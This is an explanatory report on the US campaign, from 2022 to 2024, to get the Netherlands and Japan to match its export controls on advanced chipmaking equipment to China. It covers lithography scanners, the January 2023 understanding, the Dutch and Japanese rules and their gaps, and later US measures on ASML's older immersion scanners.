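# How the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to match its October 2022 chip controls

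## What the October 2022 rules left open, and why US officials wanted allies to match them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the main makers of these machines outside the United States, had not yet agreed to anything similar. Over the next four years two US administrations pressed both countries, first to match the October 2022 rules and then to go further.

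Three officials led the campaign under President Joe Biden: Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary; and Alan Estevez, who headed BIS. By late January 2023 they had an unpublished understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Understanding what they wanted requires knowing what the machines do and which ones a Chinese factory could still buy after 7 October.

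### The machines and the firms that make them

A chip factory builds circuits on a disc of silicon, one layer at a time. For each layer, machines known as chipmaking equipment deposit a thin film on the disc, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material and inspect the result. Three American firms are among the largest suppliers of this equipment. Applied Materials and Lam Research mostly make machines for depositing and etching, and KLA makes machines for inspection. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, competes with Applied Materials and Lam and also makes machines that coat the disc with light-sensitive chemicals before printing.

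ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan make the scanners used in lithography, the step that projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington put the two countries' combined 2019 share of the world market at more than 99 percent.

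Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners are the next most advanced. They use 193-nanometre light and pass it through a film of water above the silicon wafer, which lets the lens resolve more detail than it could in air. ASML and Nikon have both sold these since the mid-2000s. A factory can print features much finer than an immersion scanner's nominal limit by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a technique called multiple patterning. Older machines use the same light without water, or light of longer wavelengths.

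The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV sales to China in 2019, so the argument after October 2022 was mainly about immersion scanners. China had no replacement for them. Its leading lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had built only prototypes of a dry 193-nanometre machine, and Allen and Benson placed it more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese.

### What BIS restricted and what it left alone

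Chipmakers sort their manufacturing methods into generations, or nodes, which they label in nanometres; a smaller number means a newer method and denser circuits. BIS drew its line through these generations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set thresholds for factories in China that make any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that are not flat;
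- DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND, the memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more.

A seller who knew what such a factory made now needed a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction. BIS also required a licence to send 11 types of advanced tool to any factory in China, whatever it made. Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban. Factories in China owned by American or allied companies got case-by-case review.

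Allen and Benson illustrate the difference with SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Its 14-nanometre factories could expect to be refused every American tool, while its 28-nanometre factories could still buy general-purpose American tools, though not the 11 listed types.

Besides controlling goods, BIS required Americans to get a licence before shipping or servicing machines for the advanced factories, even if the machines were foreign-made. It also restricted the parts that Chinese toolmakers would need to build copies.

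BIS also restricted chips made abroad. It used the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made in other countries if their makers used US technology, software or tools. Three weeks later, Estevez discussed the rule at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in an event transcribed as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said, for example, that if a Chinese company designed an advanced chip and expected the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it, TSMC could no longer make it and sell it back.

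Swanson (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* that BIS did not use the rule in this way on foreign chipmaking machines. The omission looks deliberate. Soon after the rules came out, Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade and security official, wrote in War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* that Washington had exempted foreign tools while it negotiated.

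Under the October 2022 rules, a Chinese company planning a new line for 14-nanometre logic chips could not expect to buy deposition tools from Applied Materials or inspection tools from KLA, because both firms needed a licence that BIS would almost certainly refuse. American engineers could not install or service tools the company bought elsewhere. But it could still order an immersion scanner from ASML, because the sale needed neither a US nor a Dutch licence at the time, and ASML's Dutch engineers could maintain it.

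Chipmaking requires other tools besides scanners, and Tokyo Electron already sold alternatives to the American tools for some of the other steps. No company outside the United States sold an alternative to the 11 listed types, but US officials worried that a Japanese or Dutch firm might develop one once its American competitors had to leave the Chinese market. Officials use the term "backfilling" for a foreign firm selling what a US firm can no longer sell.

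Allen and Benson explain why backfilling had become more likely. Previously, a Dutch or Japanese firm challenging an entrenched American supplier would have had to spend billions of dollars on research, perhaps tens of billions, to win a small and unprofitable share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, sales there alone might cover that cost, and the new supplier could then compete for American firms' customers everywhere else. They estimate that China would need decades to replace the missing tools on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They do not show how they reached the shorter figure, which is hard to reconcile with the research costs they describe. The danger from machines already on sale, especially immersion scanners, was more immediate and did not depend on such estimates.

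### The case officials put to allies

In a speech on 16 September 2022, before the rules appeared, Sullivan abandoned what he called the "sliding scale", the old policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of rivals (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. This made allies matter more. The United States could tolerate a foreign firm selling China somewhat older machines when it wanted only a two-generation lead, but it had to care about every supplier if it wanted the widest possible lead.

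Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on Sullivan's staff, raised backfilling at a think-tank event, transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). Chhabra said it made no sense to restrict a technology and then watch a firm in another country take the market share, because that would "defeat the point of the control" and cost the American firm its sales as well. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who ran export administration under Estevez, was still making the same argument to Congress in January 2024. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2024) compares imposing controls alone, when other key suppliers do not, to "damming half the river". Kendler allowed that the United States sometimes dominates a technology enough to act by itself, but said such cases were rare.

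American toolmakers made the commercial argument for matching controls. Estevez said at CNAS that they asked him for fairness, meaning the same limits on their foreign competitors. In November 2022 Raimondo told companies that allies might need another six to nine months, and the companies complained that Dutch and Japanese rivals were supplying China in the meantime, according to AJOT's *US Tech Battle With China Is Supported by Allies and Foreign Firms*.

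None of this gave the Dutch or Japanese governments a reason to act, because ASML and Tokyo Electron gained when American firms lost sales to them. US officials therefore told allies that China threatened them too. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 November 2022, Commerce Secretary Raimondo said of competition with China that "we cannot go at it alone" and that her foreign counterparts voiced similar concerns about Chinese behaviour (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). National Law Review's *What Happened Last Week* reported that she hoped allies "will take steps similar to ours" on chipmaking tools.

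At the CNAS event, Debby Wu of Bloomberg asked Estevez why Japan and the Netherlands should accept damage similar to that facing Lam Research, which had just said its China sales would fall significantly, without compensation. Estevez answered that China's military build-up, its merging of civilian and military industry and its human rights abuses harmed allies as well as the United States. He said allies "need to protect themselves too" and that Washington would share its information about the threat.

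That answer addressed motive, but Estevez offered no compensation for lost sales. Kilcrease, writing that autumn, thought Washington should at least promise political and economic support to any country that China punished for joining. Allen and Benson thought new subsidised factories in the United States, Europe and Asia might make up for the lost sales by buying the machines that China no longer could, but they admitted this would take "more than a few strokes of luck". Kilcrease also doubted that Washington and its allies disagreed much about China itself, since European and Asian governments had grown warier of Beijing. But those governments were far less willing than Washington to cut economic ties over their concerns, and some might see the controls as protectionism. Estevez was still responding to that suspicion a year later, when he told an audience in Japan that the controls were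 not "economic protectionism", according to Export Compliance Daily's *In Japan, BIS Leader Stresses Targeted, Collaborative Export Controls*.

### Moving first

Martijn Rasser, who chaired the event at CNAS, asked Estevez why the United States had not waited until its allies agreed. Estevez said that the timing "just worked out", and that the administration decided to go ahead once BIS had the long and complex rule ready. He also argued that allies had kept telling Washington to show it had "skin in the game", and that the October rules were a "down payment" that did so.

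Controlling the 11 listed tools posed little immediate risk to American market share because, by Estevez's own account, no foreign firm made them. But BIS had also cut off the advanced Chinese factories from every other American tool, including those for which Tokyo Electron had a ready alternative. Lam's forecast suggests that American toolmakers would lose business under the rules.

Allen and Benson call the decision "a major diplomatic gamble", and give better reasons for it than Estevez did. Chinese chipmakers were rushing to buy equipment because they expected controls, so every month of talks meant more machines in Chinese factories. Washington also wanted to show that it would bear any costs it asked allies to bear. And the United States could reshape the Chinese industry alone for a short while, which gave it time to negotiate. If the talks had failed, American firms would have lost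 revenue and foreign competitors would have grown stronger, with almost no effect on China's military technology.

They wrote this in early 2023, after the January understanding, and judged that the gamble had succeeded. Knowing the outcome made that judgement easier, and the terms were still secret. The prospects looked worse in the autumn of 2022. AJOT reported that talks with the Dutch and Japanese had stalled after the United States went ahead, and Kilcrease called early official estimates of how fast allies would sign up "wildly optimistic". Estevez told CNAS that he was "very bullish" about a deal in the near term but declined to name a deadline.

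He specifically wanted allies to restrict tools designed for 14 nanometres and below, along with tools for memory chips beyond the October thresholds. He accepted that a determined chipmaker could use older equipment instead, though not at scale. Kilcrease argued that Japan and the Netherlands should block substitutes for the US-only tools and control the machines that only their own firms could supply, but need not copy the American list line by line.

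### The carve-out and the reach of US law

Estevez also offered allies an incentive. When Kilcrease, who was in the audience at CNAS, asked whether countries that adopted similar controls would be exempt from the foreign direct product rule, he replied, "we'd give them a carve-out on that." The United States had done this earlier in 2022, when it exempted 37 countries from the foreign reach of its Russia controls once they had committed to equivalent steps.

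BIS had not applied the rule to Dutch or Japanese machines as it had to chips, so an exemption would have made no immediate difference to most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales. The offer mattered mainly if Washington might extend the rule later. Estevez said that he believed in using it judiciously, and added that "when we have to use it, we're going to use it." When a Financial Times reporter asked whether he had given allies a date by which to agree or face harsher rules, he would not describe the talks, but said that the United States did not enter them "in a coercive manner". BIS extended the rule to foreign machines in December 2024 and exempted Japan and the Netherlands, The Columbian reported.

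Kilcrease warned that allies tend to see such reach as bullying, whatever tone the United States takes. European governments had resented American sanctions on European firms that did lawful business with Iran, and that resentment helped produce an EU instrument for retaliating against economic coercion. Estevez reported little friction over the chip rules. He thought some governments rather liked the United States to be "the bad guy" because it gave them an excuse.

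Jon Bateman, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also raised a commercial objection, asking whether the rule would push foreign companies to remove American parts and software from their products to escape American jurisdiction. Estevez said that BIS always assessed this risk, and that the way to avoid it was to make agreements with countries, not companies. If a government imposed similar controls under its own law, he said, he would not need the foreign direct product rule, "and then that problem goes away."

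This reasoning holds only if the allied government agrees to adopt controls. A Dutch firm gains nothing by removing American components if Dutch law blocks the sale anyway. But until an ally agrees, each threat to use the rule gives its firms another reason to design products without American components.

### Why a small group

Export controls can be unilateral (imposed by one country), multilateral (agreed through a standing regime with many members), or plurilateral (imposed by a small group of countries that supply the goods). The obvious multilateral regime for controlling chipmaking equipment was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime set up after the Cold War whose members agree on common lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all belong to it. In the October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to replace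 its unilateral controls if a multilateral regime adopted controls on the same items.

The Wassenaar Arrangement was unlikely to change its control list soon, because every member must consent and Russia is a member. Allen and Benson note that Russia, under heavy technology controls since its invasion of Ukraine, had made clear it would veto any reform of the list. The process is slow even without a veto. Kendler told Congress that Wassenaar's technical experts meet three times a year, and that regimes of this kind "can be slow to shape a needed control".

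The existing list did not cover immersion scanners. It covered a lithography machine only if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or if the finest feature it could print measured 45 nanometres or less. Members calculated that feature size by multiplying the wavelength by 0.35 and dividing by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. An advanced immersion scanner uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, just above the limit. The formula also ignores multiple patterning, a technique that factories use to print much finer features with these scanners than the formula implies.

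A small group could avoid these problems. Chhabra told Brookings that "a handful of countries" do most of the business in any given sector, so there was little need for a large meeting. The talks also concerned some of the most profitable companies in the countries involved, and confidentiality is hard to keep in a large meeting. Washington had a recent precedent for working outside the old regimes, having aligned its Russia controls with 38 partners. By 2024 Kendler was calling such plurilateral work "fundamental to BIS's approach" and had set up an office to run it.

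Working outside Wassenaar avoided the Russian veto but created a legal problem. Many allies had based their export laws on the multilateral regimes, and Kendler said that some countries' laws had long barred controls on anything outside them. Kilcrease pointed to "catch-all" powers over goods that might be used for weapons of mass destruction, but governments had rarely used these powers, and never to list large numbers of commercial products. Allen and Benson identified Article 4 of the EU's export control regulation as a similar power that the Dutch could use. They suggested that BIS had it in mind when it wrote at length about Chinese nuclear weapons and missiles in the October rule. If the Dutch cabinet accepted the link between chips and these weapons, it could require licences for immersion scanners without a vote in parliament, where it had a thin majority.

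## How the January 2023 understanding was reached and carried out

American officials had been pressing the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment since 2018. That year the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV scanner, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes how the first Trump administration tried to stop the delivery.

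US officials first looked for a way to block the sale of ASML's machine to China under US law. The de minimis rule lets the United States claim jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain more than a set share of US-origin parts, which was 25 percent of the value for many high-tech goods bound for China. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that it fell short of the threshold, according to one person familiar with the matter, so the United States had to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop it. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, the deputy national security adviser raised the sale again with the Dutch delegation, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired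 the technology.

ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not issue a new one during the usual eight-week review period, and it declined to explain individual cases. The timing suggests that the pressure worked. The Commerce Department was also considering a lower threshold for some goods, which could have given Washington legal authority over such sales.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt a presumption of denial for licences to export EUV and immersion lithography machines to China. Allen and Benson quote the commission as reasoning that Chinese firms would then struggle to make 7- or 5-nanometre chips at scale, and that their output at 16 nanometres and below would suffer as they lost the ability to repair or replace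 their existing machines.

Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves took the idea to the Netherlands around June 2022, where he visited ASML's headquarters and met its chief executive, Peter Wennink, according to van Gerven (2022) in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. Factories in China, both Chinese and foreign-owned, had provided 14.7 percent of ASML's revenue in 2021, all of it from selling and supporting DUV machines.

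### From the October rules to the White House meetings

After BIS published the October 2022 rules, more senior officials took up the request. Estevez told CNAS on 27 October that he, Sullivan and Raimondo were "all on the phone" about it and that he expected a deal "in the near term". A few days later, *US to Amp Up Pressure on Dutch to Block Chip Gear Sales* (Leonard, Koc and Wu, 2022) reported that Estevez and Chhabra were due in the Netherlands that month for talks. The people who described the plan did not expect the trip to produce an agreement.

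Raimondo was more confident in public than in private. In early November she told CNBC, "I think you will see Japan and Netherlands follow our lead." Free Malaysia Today's *US pressures Japan and Netherlands over China chip curbs* noted that this was apparently the first time a senior US official had named the two countries. The same month she gave American companies her estimate of six to nine more months. She and Estevez were both roughly right. The governments reached their understanding within three months, but the first allied rules took effect only in July 2023.

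The United States first hoped to bring the Netherlands in through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for transatlantic economic policy, according to van Gerven's *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion* (2023), which draws on reporting by Politico. The council could not settle the matter because each EU member state decides on its own export licences.

In December, the United States raised its request to Japan to ministerial level. The Asia Business Daily's *US Requests Japan to Join Semiconductor Export Restrictions Against China* cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Sankei that this seemed to be the first direct request between cabinet members.

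On 12 December the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that there was an accord on limiting chip technology exports to China. At the White House the same day, a reporter asked Sullivan about an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. Sullivan said he was pleased with the "candor, the substance, and the intensity" of the talks and hoped for "broad alignment", but he would not say whether the three countries had an agreement in principle (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2022). The Dutch government told members of parliament who asked about the newspaper's story that no change of policy was at issue "at this moment".

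President Biden then raised the subject himself in meetings with the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 13 January 2023 and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, on 17 January. Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said Kishida had told Biden that he was studying the issue carefully and would respond appropriately, according to Dawn's *Biden, Japanese PM Kishida held 'very productive' talks on China export controls* (2023). Rutte told Dutch television that "step by step" the two sides would reach a good outcome. China's foreign ministry had already appealed to both countries to "do the right thing" and uphold the multilateral trade system, according to Madhani and Corder's *Biden hosts Netherlands prime minister for talks on semiconductors, Ukraine* (2023).

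### What the two allies were weighing

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, had told the newspaper NRC in November that "the Netherlands will not copy the American measures one-to-one," as translated in The Japan Times. She said her government would make its own assessment, in consultation with partners such as Japan and the United States.

In December 2020, almost two years before the October rules, the Dutch cabinet adopted three aims for export controls on chip technology: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid strategic dependence on other countries, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher described them in a letter to parliament on 1 December 2022 (*Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022). The third aim could be an argument against an export ban as easily as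 for one, because ASML funds its research from sales, which a ban would reduce.

By January Schreinemacher had conceded part of the American case, saying that Washington had "justified worries" about the world's reliance on Asia for advanced chips and about the chips' military uses, according to Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls*. But she objected to how the request had grown. She said the two governments had been talking for a long time when the Americans "came up with new rules in October", and that two years of pressure did not mean the Dutch now had to "sign on the dotted line".

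Benson told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese, like the Americans, feared that foreign competitors would replace them in China and that they could eventually lose their technical edge as a result. Wennink expected the competition to come from China itself. Two days before the talks concluded, he said that China would learn to build the machines if it could not buy them: "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there."

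Japan had a large export industry at stake, while the Dutch debate centered on a single company. Japan exported about ¥3 trillion of chipmaking equipment between January and September 2022, more than 4 percent of all its exports, and about ¥970 billion of that went to China, according to Free Malaysia Today. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs Japan's export controls, interviewed companies about the effects of the American rules. Its minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, later said that none had reported a significant direct impact, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). But the companies were describing only the effects of the American rules, and matching Japanese rules could cost them far more.

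At the same press conference, a reporter asked Nishimura why Japan should join another American strategy. Japan led the world in chips in the 1980s, and many Japanese blame a trade agreement with the United States for the industry's decline. Nishimura answered that companies had invested behind closed doors and spread their engineers too thinly, though he granted that American hostility to industrial policy had discouraged the Japanese government from helping. This time, he said, Japan would rebuild its industry in cooperation with the United States and Europe, with ¥1.3 trillion in new support.

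Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo professor who advises METI, thinks Japan's government did not need much forcing. In ChinaTalk's *Japan's Economic Security Renaissance*, a 2024 interview, he called US pressure "a good excuse" for accepting limits on equipment for high-end chips, because it made the limits easier to justify to shareholders. Japanese officials had distrusted China as a trading partner since 2010, when it stopped exporting rare earth metals to Japan during a dispute over an arrested fishing captain. But Suzuki also said Japan was "hiding behind the United States too much" in its dealings with Beijing.

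Some Europeans saw the American pressure as plain coercion. Belgium's prime minister, Alexander De Croo, accused the United States of "bullying" the Netherlands, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Van Gerven argued that the Dutch had little choice while Washington could impose its own measures on ASML. The United States could indeed have extended the foreign direct product rule to machines or lowered the de minimis threshold. But the Dutch had more room than van Gerven suggests, since the rule they eventually wrote left out some of the immersion scanners that Washington had wanted them to block.

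### The understanding of 27 January 2023

Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington at the end of January for talks that Sullivan led. John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, confirmed this on 27 January and said the agenda included the security of emerging technologies and aid to Ukraine (Durbin and Madhani 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*). He would not say whether the three governments had agreed on chips.

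The three governments published no text, so the first accounts of the terms came from unnamed people. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion scanners and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. One of Swanson's sources also described at least some restrictions on DUV machines. ASML (2023) referred only to "steps" towards an agreement in its statement on 28 January, and said it understood that the agreement would cover advanced chipmaking technology, including lithography.

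About a month later, Allen and Benson reported a second term. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to them that the allies had agreed to prevent their companies from backfilling, as well as to restrict advanced lithography. Allen and Benson inferred that the lithography restrictions must start at immersion scanners, partly because the Dutch were already blocking EUV sales and so must have conceded something more. They also inferred that both allies would copy the American distinction between Chinese-owned factories and foreign-owned factories in China. The rules that followed partly matched their inference about immersion scanners. The rules do not include the ownership distinction, although officials could still apply it when they decide on licences.

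Some officials told Allen and Benson that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had not yet settled some details. The weaker word also fit Tokyo's public statements. On 14 February, more than two weeks after the talks, Nishimura said that Japan had not decided to tighten its controls on chipmaking equipment. A week earlier, an influential ruling-party lawmaker had said that Japan might choose milder restrictions than the American ones (Takenaka and Kelly 2023, *Japan may opt for milder chip-equipment curbs on China than U.S.*).

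Fear of Chinese retaliation seems to explain most of the secrecy. China had punished other countries through trade before, and Allen and Benson thought all three governments kept quiet hoping to make retaliation less likely. They credit the Biden administration with giving up a signing ceremony because its allies wanted discretion. Rutte said on the day of the talks that the topic was so sensitive that his government would communicate about it "in a very limited way", and that any result might never become very visible. Suzuki, however, said fear of retaliation was not a major theme in Japan, since China would use economic coercion whether or not Japan provoked it, though he was speaking a year later, when Japan's rules were already in force.

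### The Japanese and Dutch rules

The Netherlands and Japan both had to find a legal basis for controlling goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement did not cover. Suzuki said Japan had never before restricted exports of items that an international regime had not already listed.

The Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU export control regulation, which lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Allen and Benson had expected the cabinet to use Article 4, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, but under Article 9 the Dutch did not have to tie each sale to a nuclear or missile programme. Dutch law let the minister draw up the list of goods by ministerial order, whereas ASML had expected parliament to pass new laws. Other EU countries could then adopt the same controls, although none had ever used that provision.

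On 8 March 2023, Schreinemacher announced the planned controls in a letter to parliament (*Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). She called the choice of equipment "surgical" and promised to propose the same controls to Wassenaar members, though she admitted that Russia could block them. The government published the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

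The Dutch government's order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), brings immersion scanners under control by changing one factor in the Wassenaar formula from 0.35 to 0.25. An advanced immersion scanner, which the old formula put just above the limit of 45 nanometres, now comes out at 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, and falls below it. A dry scanner using the same light stays above the limit because a lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so its result cannot drop below about 48 nanometres.

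Under the order's second test, a scanner needed a licence only if it could also align a new pattern with an existing one on the wafer to within 1.50 nanometres. Alignment matters most in multiple patterning, where a small error between exposures can ruin the circuit. The order did not cover older immersion scanners that align less precisely.

The Dutch list also includes three kinds of deposition tool, the protective membranes used with EUV masks, and the equipment that makes those membranes. American firms are strong in deposition, so the deposition entries may reflect the promise not to backfill. The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it did not expect a material effect.

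Japan's list was longer. Nishimura announced 23 items on 31 March at another METI press conference (2023), and the ministry issued the final rules on 23 May, to take effect on 23 July. The rules cover machines for cleaning, deposition, annealing (heat treatment), etching and testing as well as lithography, according to Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023). The list includes immersion scanners, which Japan had not previously controlled.

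Neither government named China. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the Dutch measure "country-neutral". Nishimura said that Japan had no particular country in mind and was not trying to "follow suit with" the American rules. An unnamed minister told Reuters, in remarks repeated by the business news site Verdict, that Japan cannot legally single out a country unless it is directly involved in a conflict. Nishimura's press conference is consistent with this, since he announced a ban on certain exports to Russia before he turned to chipmaking equipment.

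The neutrality of Japan's controls was partly a matter of wording. Hideki Tomoshige explains in CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* that Japanese firms can ship listed goods to countries such as the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan under a general licence. For China they need a licence for each sale or, at best, a licence limited to specified goods and an established customer. But about 160 countries are in the same position as China, and Nishimura insisted that the measure was "not an export ban but a control". Officials would allow a sale if they saw no risk of military use.

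### Where the allied rules fell short

The United States had announced a presumption of denial for licences to supply advanced Chinese-owned factories, meaning that exporters should expect refusal. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan published a similar policy. Dutch officials weigh each application on its merits, but Allen and Benson pointed out that the government could privately adopt a presumption of denial. Outsiders could therefore know which machines needed a Dutch licence but not how often the government would grant one.

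A larger gap was the machines that neither list mentioned. BIS controlled American tools of almost every kind if they were going to an advanced factory, whereas the Japanese and Dutch rules controlled only particular types of machine. If SMIC wanted to equip a 14-nanometre line, Applied Materials needed a licence to sell it even an ordinary deposition tool, while Tokyo Electron needed no new licence for a competing tool unless it was among the 23 items. The allies had restricted backfilling for the listed machines, but their companies could still take over American business in everything else.

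The American rules also restricted the work of US engineers at advanced Chinese factories. Tomoshige notes that Japanese law had no similar limit for Japanese nationals living abroad, and that adding one would require amending the country's foreign trade act. The Dutch order controls exports of equipment, parts, software and technology, but does not restrict Dutch citizens working in China. Servicing machines already in China later became a separate dispute.

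Tomoshige lists two further differences. First, Japan had no binding control on re-exports, so once a listed machine had lawfully reached a second country, Japanese law did not stop its owner from sending it on to China. METI could ask exporters to report such transfers but could not punish those that failed to. Second, Japan did not screen its companies' investments in foreign chipmaking, but the United States had no such system for Japan to match and was still considering one.

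Some of these gaps came from the law and others from choice. A later CSIS study, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, concluded that missing legal powers could not alone explain why allied controls lagged behind American ones, and that willingness to act and capacity to enforce also mattered. The Dutch omission of older immersion scanners looks like a choice, because the same ministerial order could have covered them with a looser alignment threshold. In spring 2023 the Dutch government told members of parliament that it would consider controlling more common technology if exporting it might harm security, but would take the international level playing field into account.

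## Further US demands, October 2023 to January 2025

The Netherlands and Japan announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese rules did not start until July and the Dutch rules until September, which gave Chinese chipmakers several months to buy machines. According to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Even after September, ASML could ship some of its newer immersion scanners under Dutch licences until the end of the year.

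In 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released the Mate 60, a smartphone with a relatively advanced processor made in China. *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) reports that some analysts thought the processor had been made with a DUV machine. The online magazine Domino Theory says Huawei and SMIC used multiple patterning to make chips beyond the usual reach of DUV machines, and that Chinese firms had stockpiled two ASML models for such work, the 1970i and the 1980i. Both were among the older immersion scanners that the 2023 Dutch order did not cover because they align patterns less precisely.

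Meanwhile, Dutch and Japanese firms were selling more to China. China was ASML's third-largest market in 2021 and 2022 and its second-largest in 2023, according to Lim. By September 2024, Domino Theory put China's share of ASML's sales at 49 percent, apparently for a recent quarter rather than a full year. In Japan, where Tokyo Electron is the main supplier, about half of equipment sales in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China.

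Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, had predicted some of these problems. He told a Senate committee in February 2023 that neither ally would restrict its citizens' work for advanced Chinese factories, block sales to named Chinese companies or limit what Chinese toolmakers could buy.

### The October 2023 rule on older scanners

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself restricted the 1970i and 1980i. A provision in its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers immersion scanners that can align one pattern with another to within 2.40 nanometres but not to within 1.50. Scanners that could align patterns to within 1.50 nanometres were already on the Dutch list.

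BIS reached these machines through the de minimis rule. The first Trump administration had tried the same route against ASML's EUV scanner but could not meet the 25 percent threshold. For the older immersion scanners, BIS now set the threshold at zero. ASML would need a US licence to ship one from the Netherlands even if American parts made up a tiny fraction of its value. (Domino Theory attributes this to the foreign direct product rule, but the regulation uses de minimis.)

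BIS limited the claim in two ways. The claim applied only to scanners destined for the development or production of advanced chips, which ASML interpreted as a limited number of Chinese factories in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement*. It also did not apply if the exporting country had put the same item on its own control list. BIS wrote that it did not need to impose additional controls in that case. The Dutch government could therefore end the American licence requirement at any time by adopting its own.

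Companies commenting on the October 2022 rules had complained that Washington was acting alone and that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was issuing the new controls in anticipation of a formal multilateral agreement, and that urgent security concerns justified acting first. Such an agreement was unrealistic because Russia could veto any change to the Wassenaar list.

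BIS also made a concession to allied companies. Americans had needed a licence to service machines in advanced Chinese factories. BIS exempted those working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, unless a Chinese company owned a majority of their employer. It said it did not want to discourage companies from hiring Americans for work that allied governments already controlled or might control later. American toolmakers were still bound by the servicing restrictions, so the exemption mostly helped their foreign competitors.

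Dutch members of parliament asked what the American rule meant for their country's sovereignty, according to a Reuters story that XM published as *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. ASML now faced two licensing systems, one for its newer immersion scanners and another for the older ones.

### The cancelled shipments and the requests on servicing

Washington also wanted to stop shipments of machines that the Dutch had already licensed. Late in 2023 Sullivan called the Dutch government about ASML's remaining deliveries to China, Bloomberg reported. On 1 January 2024 the company announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for 2023 shipments of two newer models, the 2050i and 2100i. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says this affected a small number of Chinese customers and would not materially change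 its results for the year. The company had also discussed the scope of the October rule directly with the US government.

The revocation came at the very end of the period the licence covered, so it can only have stopped the last few deliveries. But it showed that the Dutch government would withdraw permission it had already given, a bigger step than refusing a new application.

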